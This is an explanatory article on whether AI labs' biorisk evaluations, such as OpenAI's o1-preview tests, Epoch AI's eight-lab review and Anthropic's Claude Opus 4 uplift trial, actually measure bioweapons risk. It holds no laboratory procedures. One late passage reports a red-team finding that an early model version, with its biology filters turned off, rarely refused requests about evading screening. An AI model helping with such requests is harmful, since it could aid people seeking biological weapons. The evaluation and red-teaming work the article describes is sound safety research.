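# Do AI labs' biorisk evaluations measure bioweapons risk? The criticism by Luca Righetti and Epoch AI

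## The critics and the claims they examined

AI companies test whether their large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could help someone make a biological weapon. They publish some of the results in a *system card* (some labs call it a model card), a report on a model's safety tests that usually comes out with the model. Based on these tests, a company may state that the model can't give meaningful help to a *novice*, a person with little or no laboratory experience, or concede that it can no longer rule out such help.

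The dispute is over whether the published results support the statement. A model can answer most of the questions in a virology quiz and still be of little use to someone with no lab experience. It can also score badly because the testers gave it no tools and only one try, and be more useful in practice than its score suggests. In both cases the score in the system card is an imperfect measure of bioweapons risk, and the critics have mostly been arguing about how imperfect it is.

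### Two posts, a review and a trial

Luca Righetti, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the case first, in two posts on *Planned Obsolescence*, a blog about the future of AI started by Ajeya Cotra. The publishing platform Ghost lists "Dangerous capability tests should be harder" as published on 20 August 2024 and "OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear" on 21 November 2024. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Righetti probably wrote the second post in October, because he says in its first sentence that OpenAI's model o1-preview launched "last month", and the launch was in September.

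The August post is about tests in general. Labs had first tested whether models could recall biological facts, then whether they could answer questions that a web search wouldn't, and then whether they could find faults in laboratory protocols. They were also planning hands-on studies. Righetti argued that a model that fails any of these tests is probably safe, but that a pass need not convince anyone of danger, because a sceptic can always name some further obstacle that the test left out. Righetti feared that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to act on. Righetti proposed working backwards from a trial that both sides would accept, in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI help and half with only the internet.

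The second post applies the same reasoning to a single statement. In the *o1 System Card* (12 September 2024), OpenAI claimed that o1-preview did not give novices meaningful help towards a CBRN weapon. In the version that the Effective Altruism Forum reposted from Planned Obsolescence, Righetti examined the three multiple-choice tests behind this claim and found that they did not establish it, not least because the model had done about as well as human experts on one of them. Righetti did not argue that o1-preview was dangerous, and the post ends by doubting whether anyone, including OpenAI, could tell. It also credits OpenAI's safety testers with publishing enough for an outsider to check, which most other companies had not done. That disclosure also made OpenAI easier to fault than companies that published less.

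Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* in its newsletter Gradient Updates on 13 June 2025. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, and Arden Berg, an economics undergraduate at the University of Chicago, wrote the article. Ho and Berg (2025) widened the inquiry from one model to eight labs. They found no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but thought Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was largely right to take precautions anyway. They thank eleven people for feedback, including Righetti and two members of SecureBio, Seth Donoughe and Jasper Götting. SecureBio is the organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test, which the article rates as more informative than its main rivals.

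Righetti then helped run an experiment similar to the one in the August post. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the results on 18 February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, some with AI models and some without, and the two groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome. Righetti and Joe Torres of Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, are the paper's senior authors. The paper cites the Epoch AI article on the failure of question tests to capture the hands-on side of laboratory work. On 19 February, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published a commentary in which Righetti argued that labs can no longer assess the risk with biology question tests alone, because models now beat experts on most of them.

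### Affiliations and disclosed interests

Righetti is a senior research fellow at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and leads a team there on national security risks from advanced AI. GovAI's *Luca Righetti* profile lists Open Philanthropy, the UK Office for AI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as earlier employers. The trial paper instead gives Righetti's affiliation as METR. This is consistent with the *Luca Righetti* profile from MATS, a programme in which researchers mentor newcomers. In that profile, Righetti describes working with METR to make system cards and evaluations more rigorous.

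Open Philanthropy had paid for two of the three tests that Righetti examined in the post on o1-preview, ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios. Both come from FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for science. Righetti disclosed the funding in footnotes, and a note to the August post adds that Cotra, who edited the blog, had handled the ProtocolQA grant. Righetti also stated in the post on OpenAI that he wrote it in a personal capacity. Any bias from the funding would be expected to favour the tests, but Righetti questioned whether Cloning Scenarios had much to do with weapons at all. In March 2025, according to its *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, Open Philanthropy also recommended $37,000 for a study of how well experts do on SecureBio's virology test.

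The trial has closer ties to the companies. Its funders were Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Sentinel Bio and the Forum each had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues state that funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it, and they thank staff at the big labs for help with design and operations. They declare no competing interests. Some overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field. Götting and Lennart Justen, who both commented on the Epoch AI article, also sat on the committee that adjudicated the trial.

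### What hangs on the word "novice"

These arguments matter more because the labs tied their release decisions to the answer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's voluntary safety policy at the time of o1-preview, set out four levels of CBRN risk. A "low" model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A "medium" model gave experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. A "high" model let an expert develop a new kind of threat, or gave enough help that "anyone with basic training in a relevant field", such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, could create a threat. One way for a model to reach "critical" was to enable anyone, even without that training, to create a threat.

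OpenAI promised to release only models that it rated "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. Righetti pointed out that a "medium" rating required no special measures from the company. A "high" rating would have stopped it from releasing o1-preview until it had reduced the risk, for example by removing hazardous material from the training data or by training the model to refuse more reliably. OpenAI rated the model "medium". It accepted that o1-preview could help experts plan, and it attributed the whole gap between experts and everyone else to "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

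So whether the model could be released depended on a claim about beginners in the laboratory. If a company wrongly clears a model, people with a little training may get help that they should not have. If it wrongly flags one, it pays for safeguards and delays, and its customers lose useful answers about biology. In his August post, Righetti takes the consequences of wrongly flagging a model seriously, which is a large part of why he demands tests hard enough to justify them. OpenAI described the thresholds in the 2023 framework as speculative and open to refinement.

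OpenAI revised its risk levels on 15 April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) drops "low" and "medium", keeps only High and Critical, and moves nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. A model now reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help that enables them to create known threats. The framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and it measures the help against what a person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before chatbots of this kind were in common use. A model can no longer reach High by helping an expert create a new threat. Because only help for novices can now put a model at High in this category, measuring that help matters more than before. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model externally, and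 tighter security during development.

In the same document, OpenAI wrote that, until then, "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracks. This argument requires good evidence that the models have those limitations.

Anthropic has a similar threshold. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections are meant for models that could significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. Ho and Berg consider this threshold close to OpenAI's High and to its counterpart at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's wording is a little broader than OpenAI's because it covers obtaining and deploying a weapon as well as creating one.

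The larger difference is in the burden of proof. When Anthropic switched on ASL-3 for its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it called the step precautionary and provisional. It did not claim to have shown that the model could help a novice, but explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". A company can honestly say that on fairly weak evidence. OpenAI's statement about o1-preview was a denial, which needs support from a test that the model clearly failed.

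OpenAI moved towards the cautious form within a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the first under the revised framework, still placed both models below High. In June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) announced that the company expected coming models to reach that threshold, and conceded that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would get from a model's answers to a weapon. By July, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High, as Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework again, for reasons related to cyberattacks rather than biology. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework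 to classify a new model.

"Novice" means slightly different things across these sources. OpenAI's definitions allow some basic training. Hong and colleagues admitted people with up to two weeks of hands-on experience in the trial's main laboratory techniques, and half of their recruits came from biological subjects. These participants were reasonably close to OpenAI's student who has taken an introductory course. They were further from a complete layperson, and further still from a science graduate who has spent a few months in a laboratory. A would-be attacker might find it easier to recruit such a graduate than to replace one with a chatbot.

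### Three kinds of evidence

All the thresholds refer to *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the internet alone. Labs and outside researchers have tried to measure it in three ways.

- Question tests put a set of biology questions to the model itself and score the answers.
- Written uplift trials have people produce answers or plans on paper, some with a model and some without, and graders compare the results.
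- Laboratory trials make the same comparison in a *wet lab*, where the participants have to carry out the work with real biological materials.

Most question tests are *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions that a computer can usually grade. They are popular because a lab can run them on every new model and compare the scores. A score means little without an *expert baseline*, the score that human specialists reach on the same questions. On SecureBio's test, for example, expert virologists with internet access averaged only about 22% on questions from their own specialities, so a model that scored 40% would have beaten the expert average. A benchmark can support a denial when it serves as a *rule-out test*, meaning that it is easier than the real task people fear and the model clearly fails it. The failure counts only if the testers made a proper effort at *elicitation*, the use of prompting,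 tools and extra training to bring out a model's best performance. The 2023 framework included a commitment to do this, with tailored prompts and versions of the model specially trained for the misuse in question.

Written trials measure uplift more directly because they involve people. OpenAI ran an early one, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), in which biology experts and students worked on written tasks. The company found that its model GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too little to be conclusive. But someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to make the experiment work.

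The gap between the two is largely *tacit knowledge*, or know-how that is hard to put into words. Some of it is judgement, such as an experienced researcher's sense of what probably went wrong in a failed experiment, and a carefully written question can test for that. The *somatic* kind is manual skill learned by doing, and Ho and Berg note that multiple-choice questions and text-only trials generally miss it. OpenAI based its statement about o1-preview on this manual skill. The company was developing a laboratory test with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it released the model before that work was finished and reported multiple-choice scores instead.

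## Multiple-choice tests and OpenAI's claim about o1-preview

Righetti asked whether any of the three multiple-choice tests OpenAI based its denial on was a proper rule-out test. Such a test would have to be clearly easier than helping a novice through real laboratory work, and o1-preview would have to clearly fail it.

Both conditions are necessary. If a test is easier than the real task, any model that can do the real task should pass, so a model that fails probably can't do it. A pass is much weaker evidence that a model can. Suppose, for illustration, that a model able to coach a novice would pass the test 95% of the time, and a model unable to do so would pass half the time. A failure would then cut the odds that a model can coach a novice to a tenth of what they were, while a pass wouldn't quite double them. But if the test is so hard, or so far from the real task, that an able model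 would also pass only half the time, a failure doesn't change the odds.

The American and British governments' AI Safety Institutes took a similar view in a joint report on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The American institute ran the published biology tests. The institutes wrote that multiple-choice benchmarks can give a preliminary indication, particularly when they reveal "large deficiencies in knowledge relative to trained experts", but that a model that scores at or above expert level needs other kinds of test.

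### The three tests

Two of OpenAI's tests, ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, belong to LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions from FutureHouse. OpenAI treated them as "an early indicator of success with key wet lab tasks". OpenAI made the other test, which covers tacit knowledge, with Gryphon Scientific, a firm that has experience with dangerous biological agents in national security work. Neither company shared example questions from it.

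| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview, no safety training | o1-preview, near-final | o1-preview, final | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 57.4% | 74.5% | 73.1% | 81% | about 79% |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge test | 66.7% | 69.1% | 66.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Cloning Scenarios | 39.4% | 39.4% | 36.4% | not reported | 60% |

Righetti gave 74.5%, 69.1% and 39.4% as the scores of a near-final o1-preview. Judging by the order of the labels on OpenAI's charts, these scores belong to a research version without the final safety training, and the near-final launch model scored slightly lower. Righetti's argument still holds after this correction. If anything, the research version is the better guide to ability, because safety training teaches a model to refuse.

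On ProtocolQA, the model has to troubleshoot ordinary molecular biology protocols in which the question-writers have planted errors or removed details. Righetti thought this harder than many textbook exams but easier than real laboratory work, partly because the right answer is always among the options. A clear failure would have been solid evidence for OpenAI's claim. But the final model effectively tied with FutureHouse's experts, who could search the internet. It scored 81% and they scored about 79%, a difference of about two questions in 108 and well within the margin of error. OpenAI didn't state this plainly in the card, and it is unclear whether o1-preview could search the internet too.

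The Gryphon test is closer to the task of making a biological weapon, with questions about the points where missing know-how would hold someone up. OpenAI said that some answers require contacts in the field and others are known only to people who have tried the protocol themselves. Righetti thought that a clear failure on this test could be decent evidence, although outsiders couldn't say exactly how hard it was without sample questions. OpenAI wrote that o1-preview had "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o. The gap was 2.4 points, which seemed trivial to Righetti, and the near-final launch model scored the same as GPT-4o.

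The bigger problem was that OpenAI gave no expert baseline, so outsiders could not tell whether 69% was a failure. Experts often score well below 100% on such tests, partly because some answers in the keys are wrong or disputable. Righetti cited GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where only 74% of the questions had uncontroversially correct answers, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where only 43% of the virology questions were free of errors. If Gryphon's questions had similar flaws, 69% might match the experts' score. Righetti also warned that, because an attacker needs only one pathogen, a model with a modest average score could still be dangerous if it answered nearly everything about one pathogen and little about another.

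Only Cloning Scenarios showed a clear gap between o1-preview and experts. Its questions describe experiments in which a biologist copies and combines pieces of DNA over several steps, and the model has to work out the result, such as the length of the final strand. Experts with specialised software typically need 10 to 60 minutes per question and get 60% right. Guessing would get 20%, and o1-preview got 39.4%. OpenAI used only 33 questions, so the standard error is around 8.5 points, but the shortfall is probably real. FutureHouse also thinks its experts could have done better if they had tried harder.

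This test is not clearly easier than helping a novice, though. FutureHouse built it to see whether models could help professional biologists with new research. Some weapons require no cloning, and those that do may require simpler cloning than these questions cover. The only test o1-preview clearly failed was therefore the least relevant to helping a novice in a laboratory.

Other results in the same system card cast some doubt on the denial. OpenAI asked biologists with doctorates to compare models' answers to long questions about biological threats with some of the best answers from human experts. They preferred the answers from the research version of o1-preview on accuracy in 72% of comparisons, and in 74% they judged them easier to carry out in a laboratory. The model was far from clearly failing this test, though the results don't prove uplift for novices, because nobody carried out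 the answers.

### An oddity in the cloning scores

OpenAI tested five models or versions on Cloning Scenarios, and four of them scored exactly 39.4%. Righetti thought this was unlikely to happen by chance and wondered whether something was wrong with the measurement. OpenAI used 33 questions, the same number that US AISI counted in the public version of LAB-Bench, so 39.4% is 13 correct answers and the fifth score, 36.4%, is 12. In the same footnote, Righetti gave the size of the test as 41 questions, but no whole number of correct answers out of 41 gives 39.4%. The figure of 41 probably includes questions that FutureHouse kept private.

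This settles which questions OpenAI used but explains little about the tie. A shorter test has fewer possible scores, which makes ties only slightly more common. If five models had the same underlying accuracy and independent results, at least four of them would tie about once in 150 tries with 33 questions and about once in 200 with 41.

A more likely explanation is that the results were not independent. All five models came from OpenAI, and four were versions of o1. OpenAI also labelled the scores "Consensus@32", which normally means that a model answers each question 32 times and only its most common answer counts. That removes much of the luck. The models may have solved the same 13 easier questions, but this can't be confirmed from the published totals.

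### Could the model have done better?

Righetti doubted that OpenAI had elicited o1-preview's abilities on Cloning Scenarios well enough for even that low score to count as a failure. Unlike the experts, the model had no DNA software and had to solve each problem in one go rather than in small steps. Taking the most common of 32 answers doesn't help much with the lack of steps, because each answer is still an attempt at the whole problem. The model also worked alone, although the claim was about a novice using it.

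Some evidence suggests that a model can help people do well on a test it fails by itself. In August 2024, OpenAI reported that novices scored 20–30% on long written questions about biological threats when they had only the internet, and 50–70% when they also had GPT-4o. Experts with the internet scored 30–50%. A month later, as Righetti reads the o1-preview card, GPT-4o alone scored close to 0% on what seemed to be the same test. Righetti acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the questions or the grading in between, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

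The objection about software has less support so far. US AISI gave o1-preview and several other models a programming environment with packages for analysing DNA and simulating cloning. This significantly improved o1-preview's answers about DNA and protein sequences but had "no clear effect" on cloning. The result is tentative because the institute had limited time, had tuned its set-up for Claude models, and expected better-suited tools to raise the scores. Righetti also saw room for improvement, because an older Claude model seemed to score about 50% on cloning, well above o1-preview.

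Learning to use a model well can take months. Righetti gave the example of a Google security team that connected GPT-4 Turbo to specialised debugging tools several months after the model's release. The model's scores on a set of cyberattack tasks rose from roughly 5–25% to 75–100%, depending on the task. A company can allow for such gains by forecasting them. Anthropic had estimated a 30% chance that Claude 3 would cross an early-warning threshold within three months. OpenAI published no such forecast for o1-preview.

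OpenAI conceded the general point in December 2024, in the system card for o1, the full version of the model. It wrote that its evaluations "should still be seen as a lower bound for potential risks", and that people who used a model for weeks or months might get effects that the tests had missed. A lower bound can show that a model has a capability, but a company needs an upper bound to rule one out.

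### Two troubleshooting tests that disagree

Righetti suggested that OpenAI also try o1-preview on other troubleshooting tests, such as Ivanov's BioLP-bench. According to *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a model taking this test has to find the mistake that would make an experiment fail and ignore harmless changes to the protocol. The model writes its own answer instead of choosing from options, and another model grades it. Ivanov had found that o1-preview scored 36%, against an estimated 38% for experts.

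Ivanov replied in an online discussion of the post that ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench gave "highly inconsistent" results although they were supposed to measure similar things. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% on ProtocolQA and 7.1% on BioLP-bench, while GPT-4o scored 53% and 17%. Ivanov concluded that the tests might not measure what their makers thought, and added that nobody knew the cause.

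Righetti was less worried because experts and o1-preview had both scored about twice as high on ProtocolQA as on BioLP-bench, so BioLP-bench might just be twice as hard. He said the results would be inconsistent if a model matched experts on one test but not on the other. Ivanov answered that the two groups of experts might not be comparable either, because BioLP-bench had used graduate students due to a tight budget, while LAB-Bench had used scientists with doctorates.

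Righetti's answer explains the results for o1-preview but not for Ivanov's two older models. Those models have similar scores on ProtocolQA, so if BioLP-bench were simply harder, their scores on it should also be fairly close, but one scored more than twice as high as the other. A company could therefore reach a different verdict depending on which test it uses to set a cut-off. The choice of test matters less for weaker models. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, four openly available models score between 12.5% and 25% on BioLP-bench, far enough below the experts to be some evidence that the models aren't useful.

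### Expert baselines in December 2024

For the December card, OpenAI dropped Cloning Scenarios from its tests, added BioLP-bench and a set of SecureBio's virology questions, and rewrote ProtocolQA's 108 questions so that models had to answer in their own words. It also recruited 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience to set a new baseline for the rewritten questions. These changes came after Righetti's post, but the post may not have prompted them.

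The rewritten ProtocolQA, which removed the answer options, supported OpenAI's claim better than the original had. The median scientist scored 42% and the group's consensus scored 57%. Every model scored below both, including o1-preview, which had tied with the experts on the multiple-choice version. The new format is also more realistic, since a novice with a failed experiment doesn't get a list of possible faults to pick from. The BioLP-bench results were less clear. Both versions of o1 scored 33–34% and o1-preview scored 36%, only slightly below the experts' 38.4%.

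Other test-makers have also moved away from multiple choice. *LABBench2* (2026), a successor to LAB-Bench, has open answers and more realistic tasks, and models' accuracy on it is 26% to 46% lower than on the original. Harder tests make it possible for models to fail again, but a model that fails a test harder than the real task may still be able to do the task.

The December card also included the expert scores whose absence Righetti had complained about most. On the tacit knowledge test, the expert consensus was 80% and the median expert scored 57%. OpenAI described the test in the same words as in September, so the questions are probably the same, although it didn't confirm this in either card. If they are, Righetti's guess that 69% might match experts was about half right, since 69% is 12 points above the median expert and 11 points below the consensus. Even GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated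 "low" for CBRN risk, beat the median expert.

The typical expert is probably a fairer comparison than a panel for judging OpenAI's denial, because a novice without a chatbot would be lucky to have even one helpful expert to ask. o1-preview passed the test on that comparison, so the result can't support the denial.

OpenAI nevertheless repeated its September claim about hands-on skills word for word. The claim may well have been true, because none of these tests measures manual skill. But OpenAI was assuming that a lack of manual skill was what held novices back, and good scores on written questions can't confirm that.

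### From denial to precaution

Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that OpenAI's June 2025 warning about its upcoming models was mainly about amateurs. Fortune (2025) quoted Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as expecting "some of the successors of our o3" to reach a High rating. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI later gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of its next flagship model, the same High rating as ChatGPT Agent.

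OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, and that it had chosen "a precautionary approach", according to text preserved by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents. As with o1-preview, the test results were inconclusive, but this time OpenAI drew the opposite practical conclusion from the uncertainty.

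Some of OpenAI's later language is firmer. It wrote that the evaluations of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its biology model, "met our threshold for High capability". If those evaluations were mostly question tests, this means only that the model passed OpenAI's own cut-offs. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) also applies the High rating to all three models in that family, including the fastest and least expensive.

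OpenAI has also changed its elicitation. For an August update to GPT-5.6, it ran its capability tests at the highest reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". Its claim about o1-preview lacked such a bound, but running tests at higher reasoning effort does not replace testing the model with novice users.

OpenAI still uses the old questions. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from 30 October, lists the open-ended ProtocolQA alongside newer troubleshooting and prediction tests. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, separates the evaluations for High biological capability from those for Critical. OpenAI rated both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

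Several of the newer tests have little to do with novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three exploratory ones. In Bio-Probe, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In EUREKA-Bench, it develops new methods for computational biology, and OpenAI grades their novelty and accuracy separately. The third, by Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow Astra can carry out on its own, with harmless organisms. These tests help show whether a model can do research or speed it up, which was hardly at issue with o1-preview.

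Outside testers now examine safeguards as well as capabilities. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes Astra as highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. SecureBio considered a gap in the safeguards more important. When OpenAI turned off the separate filters that check for dangerous biology, an early version of Astra rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full production safeguards had refused them throughout.

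## Epoch AI's review of eight labs and the Claude Opus 4 trial

After Righetti's critique of OpenAI, Ho and Berg read eight labs' latest system cards to see what each lab tested and how much it disclosed. A lab got credit for a model if it gave even a line or two on how it had tested the model on biology and what it had found.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published results. Meta reported that it had tested its Llama 4 models but described almost nothing beyond red teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful help out of a model. As far as Ho and Berg knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had released no information on whether they had tested for biorisk, although a draft xAI policy said the company had "examined utilizing" four tests. Trials with people were rarer. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven companies,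 including xAI and DeepSeek, and listed only one trial, Anthropic's.

Benchmarks made up four of ten biology evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, two of four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and four of five for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These numbers are small, and Ho and Berg counted four LAB-Bench tests as one. Counting them separately would put Anthropic at seven of thirteen, slightly above OpenAI. The ranking of the labs is therefore uncertain, but all three clearly relied on benchmarks.

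Anthropic's biology section had grown from a few paragraphs for Claude 3 to more than ten pages for Claude 4, while OpenAI's section for o3 and o4-mini was shorter than the ones for o1 and o3-mini.

### Which benchmarks are saturated?

Three public benchmarks appeared most often: LAB-Bench, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Ho and Berg trusted the virology test most. WMDP has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology. Many of them read to Ho and Berg like a science quiz, possibly because WMDP was designed for research on making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. LAB-Bench is closer to laboratory work, but the errors in its protocols are artificial, and a real attacker could look up the correct published version.

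The virology test has 322 questions, often with images, about practical work such as troubleshooting experiments. They are meant to be questions that a web search wouldn't answer. In the version SecureBio recommends, a model has to pick every correct statement and none of the wrong ones. This is hard, and the experts scored only 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Ho and Berg thought that beating experts on this test made it somewhat more credible that models could help an amateur, but they remained wary of inferring uplift from any test in this format.

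In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic called the virology test saturated because even an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, because the best model still got more than half of the questions wrong and they found it implausible that half of the questions were faulty.

Both sides had a point. Once models beat the experts, the virology test could no longer support a claim that they were too weak to help, which was what Anthropic needed it for, but it could still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, above the score of any expert who had taken the test. *Section 2*, a summary of the risk evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives 57.4% for Mythos Preview and 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

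Ho and Berg had earlier treated the virology test as an exception to saturation, but in their closing discussion they describe the public biorisk benchmarks as "essentially entirely saturated". That is too strong even without the virology test, because Claude Opus 4 was still well below human experts on LAB-Bench's questions about scientific figures, according to Anthropic's system card.

### Anthropic's written trial

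Anthropic also reported a trial of Claude Opus 4 with human participants, who had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had 8 to 10 people, hired through two contractors. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet-only score |
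|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one critical error. Under Anthropic's thresholds, a "total uplift" of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, would create significant additional risk, and a total uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable.

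Total uplift, T, is the model group's score divided by the control group's. Anthropic didn't define raw uplift, but Ho and Berg worked out that it is probably the gap between the two scores divided by the model group's score:

raw uplift = (model score − control score) / model score = 1 − 1/T

If T is 5, raw uplift is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8, so Anthropic's two conditions for significant risk are equivalent.

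The condition was also impossible to meet if scores were capped at 100%. The control group averaged 25%, so a fivefold uplift required an average of 125%. With a cap, T could be at most 4, even if everyone who used Claude wrote a perfect plan. Ho and Berg pointed out that the threshold could make sense if scores above 100% were possible, but Anthropic didn't give the range. On a capped scale, a fivefold uplift is possible only when the control group scores 20% or less.

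In practice, the lower threshold of 2.8 mattered more. With a control score of 25%, the model score would have to reach 70% to meet it, and the Opus 4 group scored 63%, which is within the acceptable range. Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3", which was reasonable with so few participants. The card doesn't explain what the ± figures are. If they are the spread between participants, and each group had nine people, a rough 95% range for T is 1.8 to 3.6. If they are already margins of error, the range is wider. Claude very likely helped people write better plans, but the trial was too small to show whether the true value of T was above or below 2.8.

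Anthropic's other results for Opus 4 were mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity staff saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. The model scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as a sign of ASL-3 ability and one below 0.50 as grounds for ruling it out. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions about bioweapons, one fewer than the previous model and far short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. Anthropic considered the grading of this test unreliable.

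### What the labs leave out

Outsiders could do this arithmetic only because Anthropic had published its thresholds. Ho and Berg write that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear thresholds for individual biology tests.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety claims, mainly complained in a 2025 critique that companies publish results in which their models often seem to do well, then call the models safe without explaining how the results support that conclusion. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI rated it below High and didn't say what scores would have changed the rating. Google DeepMind gave multiple-choice scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison. Stein-Perlman also thought Anthropic's thresholds for the written trial and for the 33 questions were absurd. Ho and Berg mostly wanted harder tests, which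 are expensive, but a lab could provide much of the explanation Stein-Perlman wanted by adding a few paragraphs to a system card.

The labs have a good reason for some of the secrecy, because a detailed rubric for bioweapons plans could help someone make a bioweapon. Ho and Berg accepted this reason but doubted that it explained all the secrecy, since it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing whether a score can exceed 100% or how hard the testers tried to draw out a model's abilities. They also worried that labs have a motive to test lightly or report less, because a lab that finds a dangerous capability has to pay for safeguards. They therefore thought readers might put more trust in tests by government institutes, SecureBio or the research organisation RAND.

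### Hand skill and infrastructure

Even a fully transparent set of written tests would leave two objections from people who doubt that chatbots add much to biorisk.

One objection is that the hard part is hand skill (somatic tacit knowledge), which written tests don't measure. Ho and Berg suspected that sceptics overstate its importance. Virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses mention hand skill but don't treat it as clearly more important than other obstacles. The virology test also covers tacit knowledge that is a matter of judgement, so high scores on it should still worry a sceptic somewhat. But what experts emphasise in discussion is weak evidence of what would stop a beginner, and Ho and Berg themselves concluded that settling the question would probably take laboratory trials.

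The other objection is that an attacker would need laboratories that virology experts quoted by Ho and Berg describe as "expensive to assemble and operate, and difficult to acquire without being noticed". Anthropic's trial may have touched on this, since participants had to plan how to acquire a weapon, but planning to get access to a laboratory is much easier than getting it. Ho and Berg answered that quite a lot of people already have access, and that an attacker may not need such facilities.

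The first half of that answer is about a slightly different group from the novices in the AI labs' thresholds, because most people with access to a virology laboratory have training. A model might still help them, but a test of uplift for novices wouldn't measure how much.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, put more weight on such obstacles. They argued that information is only an early step in a chain that also includes materials, specialised skills, production and release, and that nobody had shown how better access to information changes the odds of completing it. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and materials. That excludes nearly everyone, but it is still a lot of people if one of them could start a pandemic.

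### Can both conclusions be right?

Ho and Berg concluded that existing evaluations "do not provide strong evidence that LLMs can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons". But they also concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, because the evaluations showed that the risk was plausible and couldn't rule it out.

Safeguards can be justified without strong evidence of danger. Suppose the tests leave someone thinking there is a 10% chance that a model could take an amateur most of the way to a bioweapon. Safeguards would still be worth paying for if they cost little compared with a tenth of the harm expected if the model had this ability.

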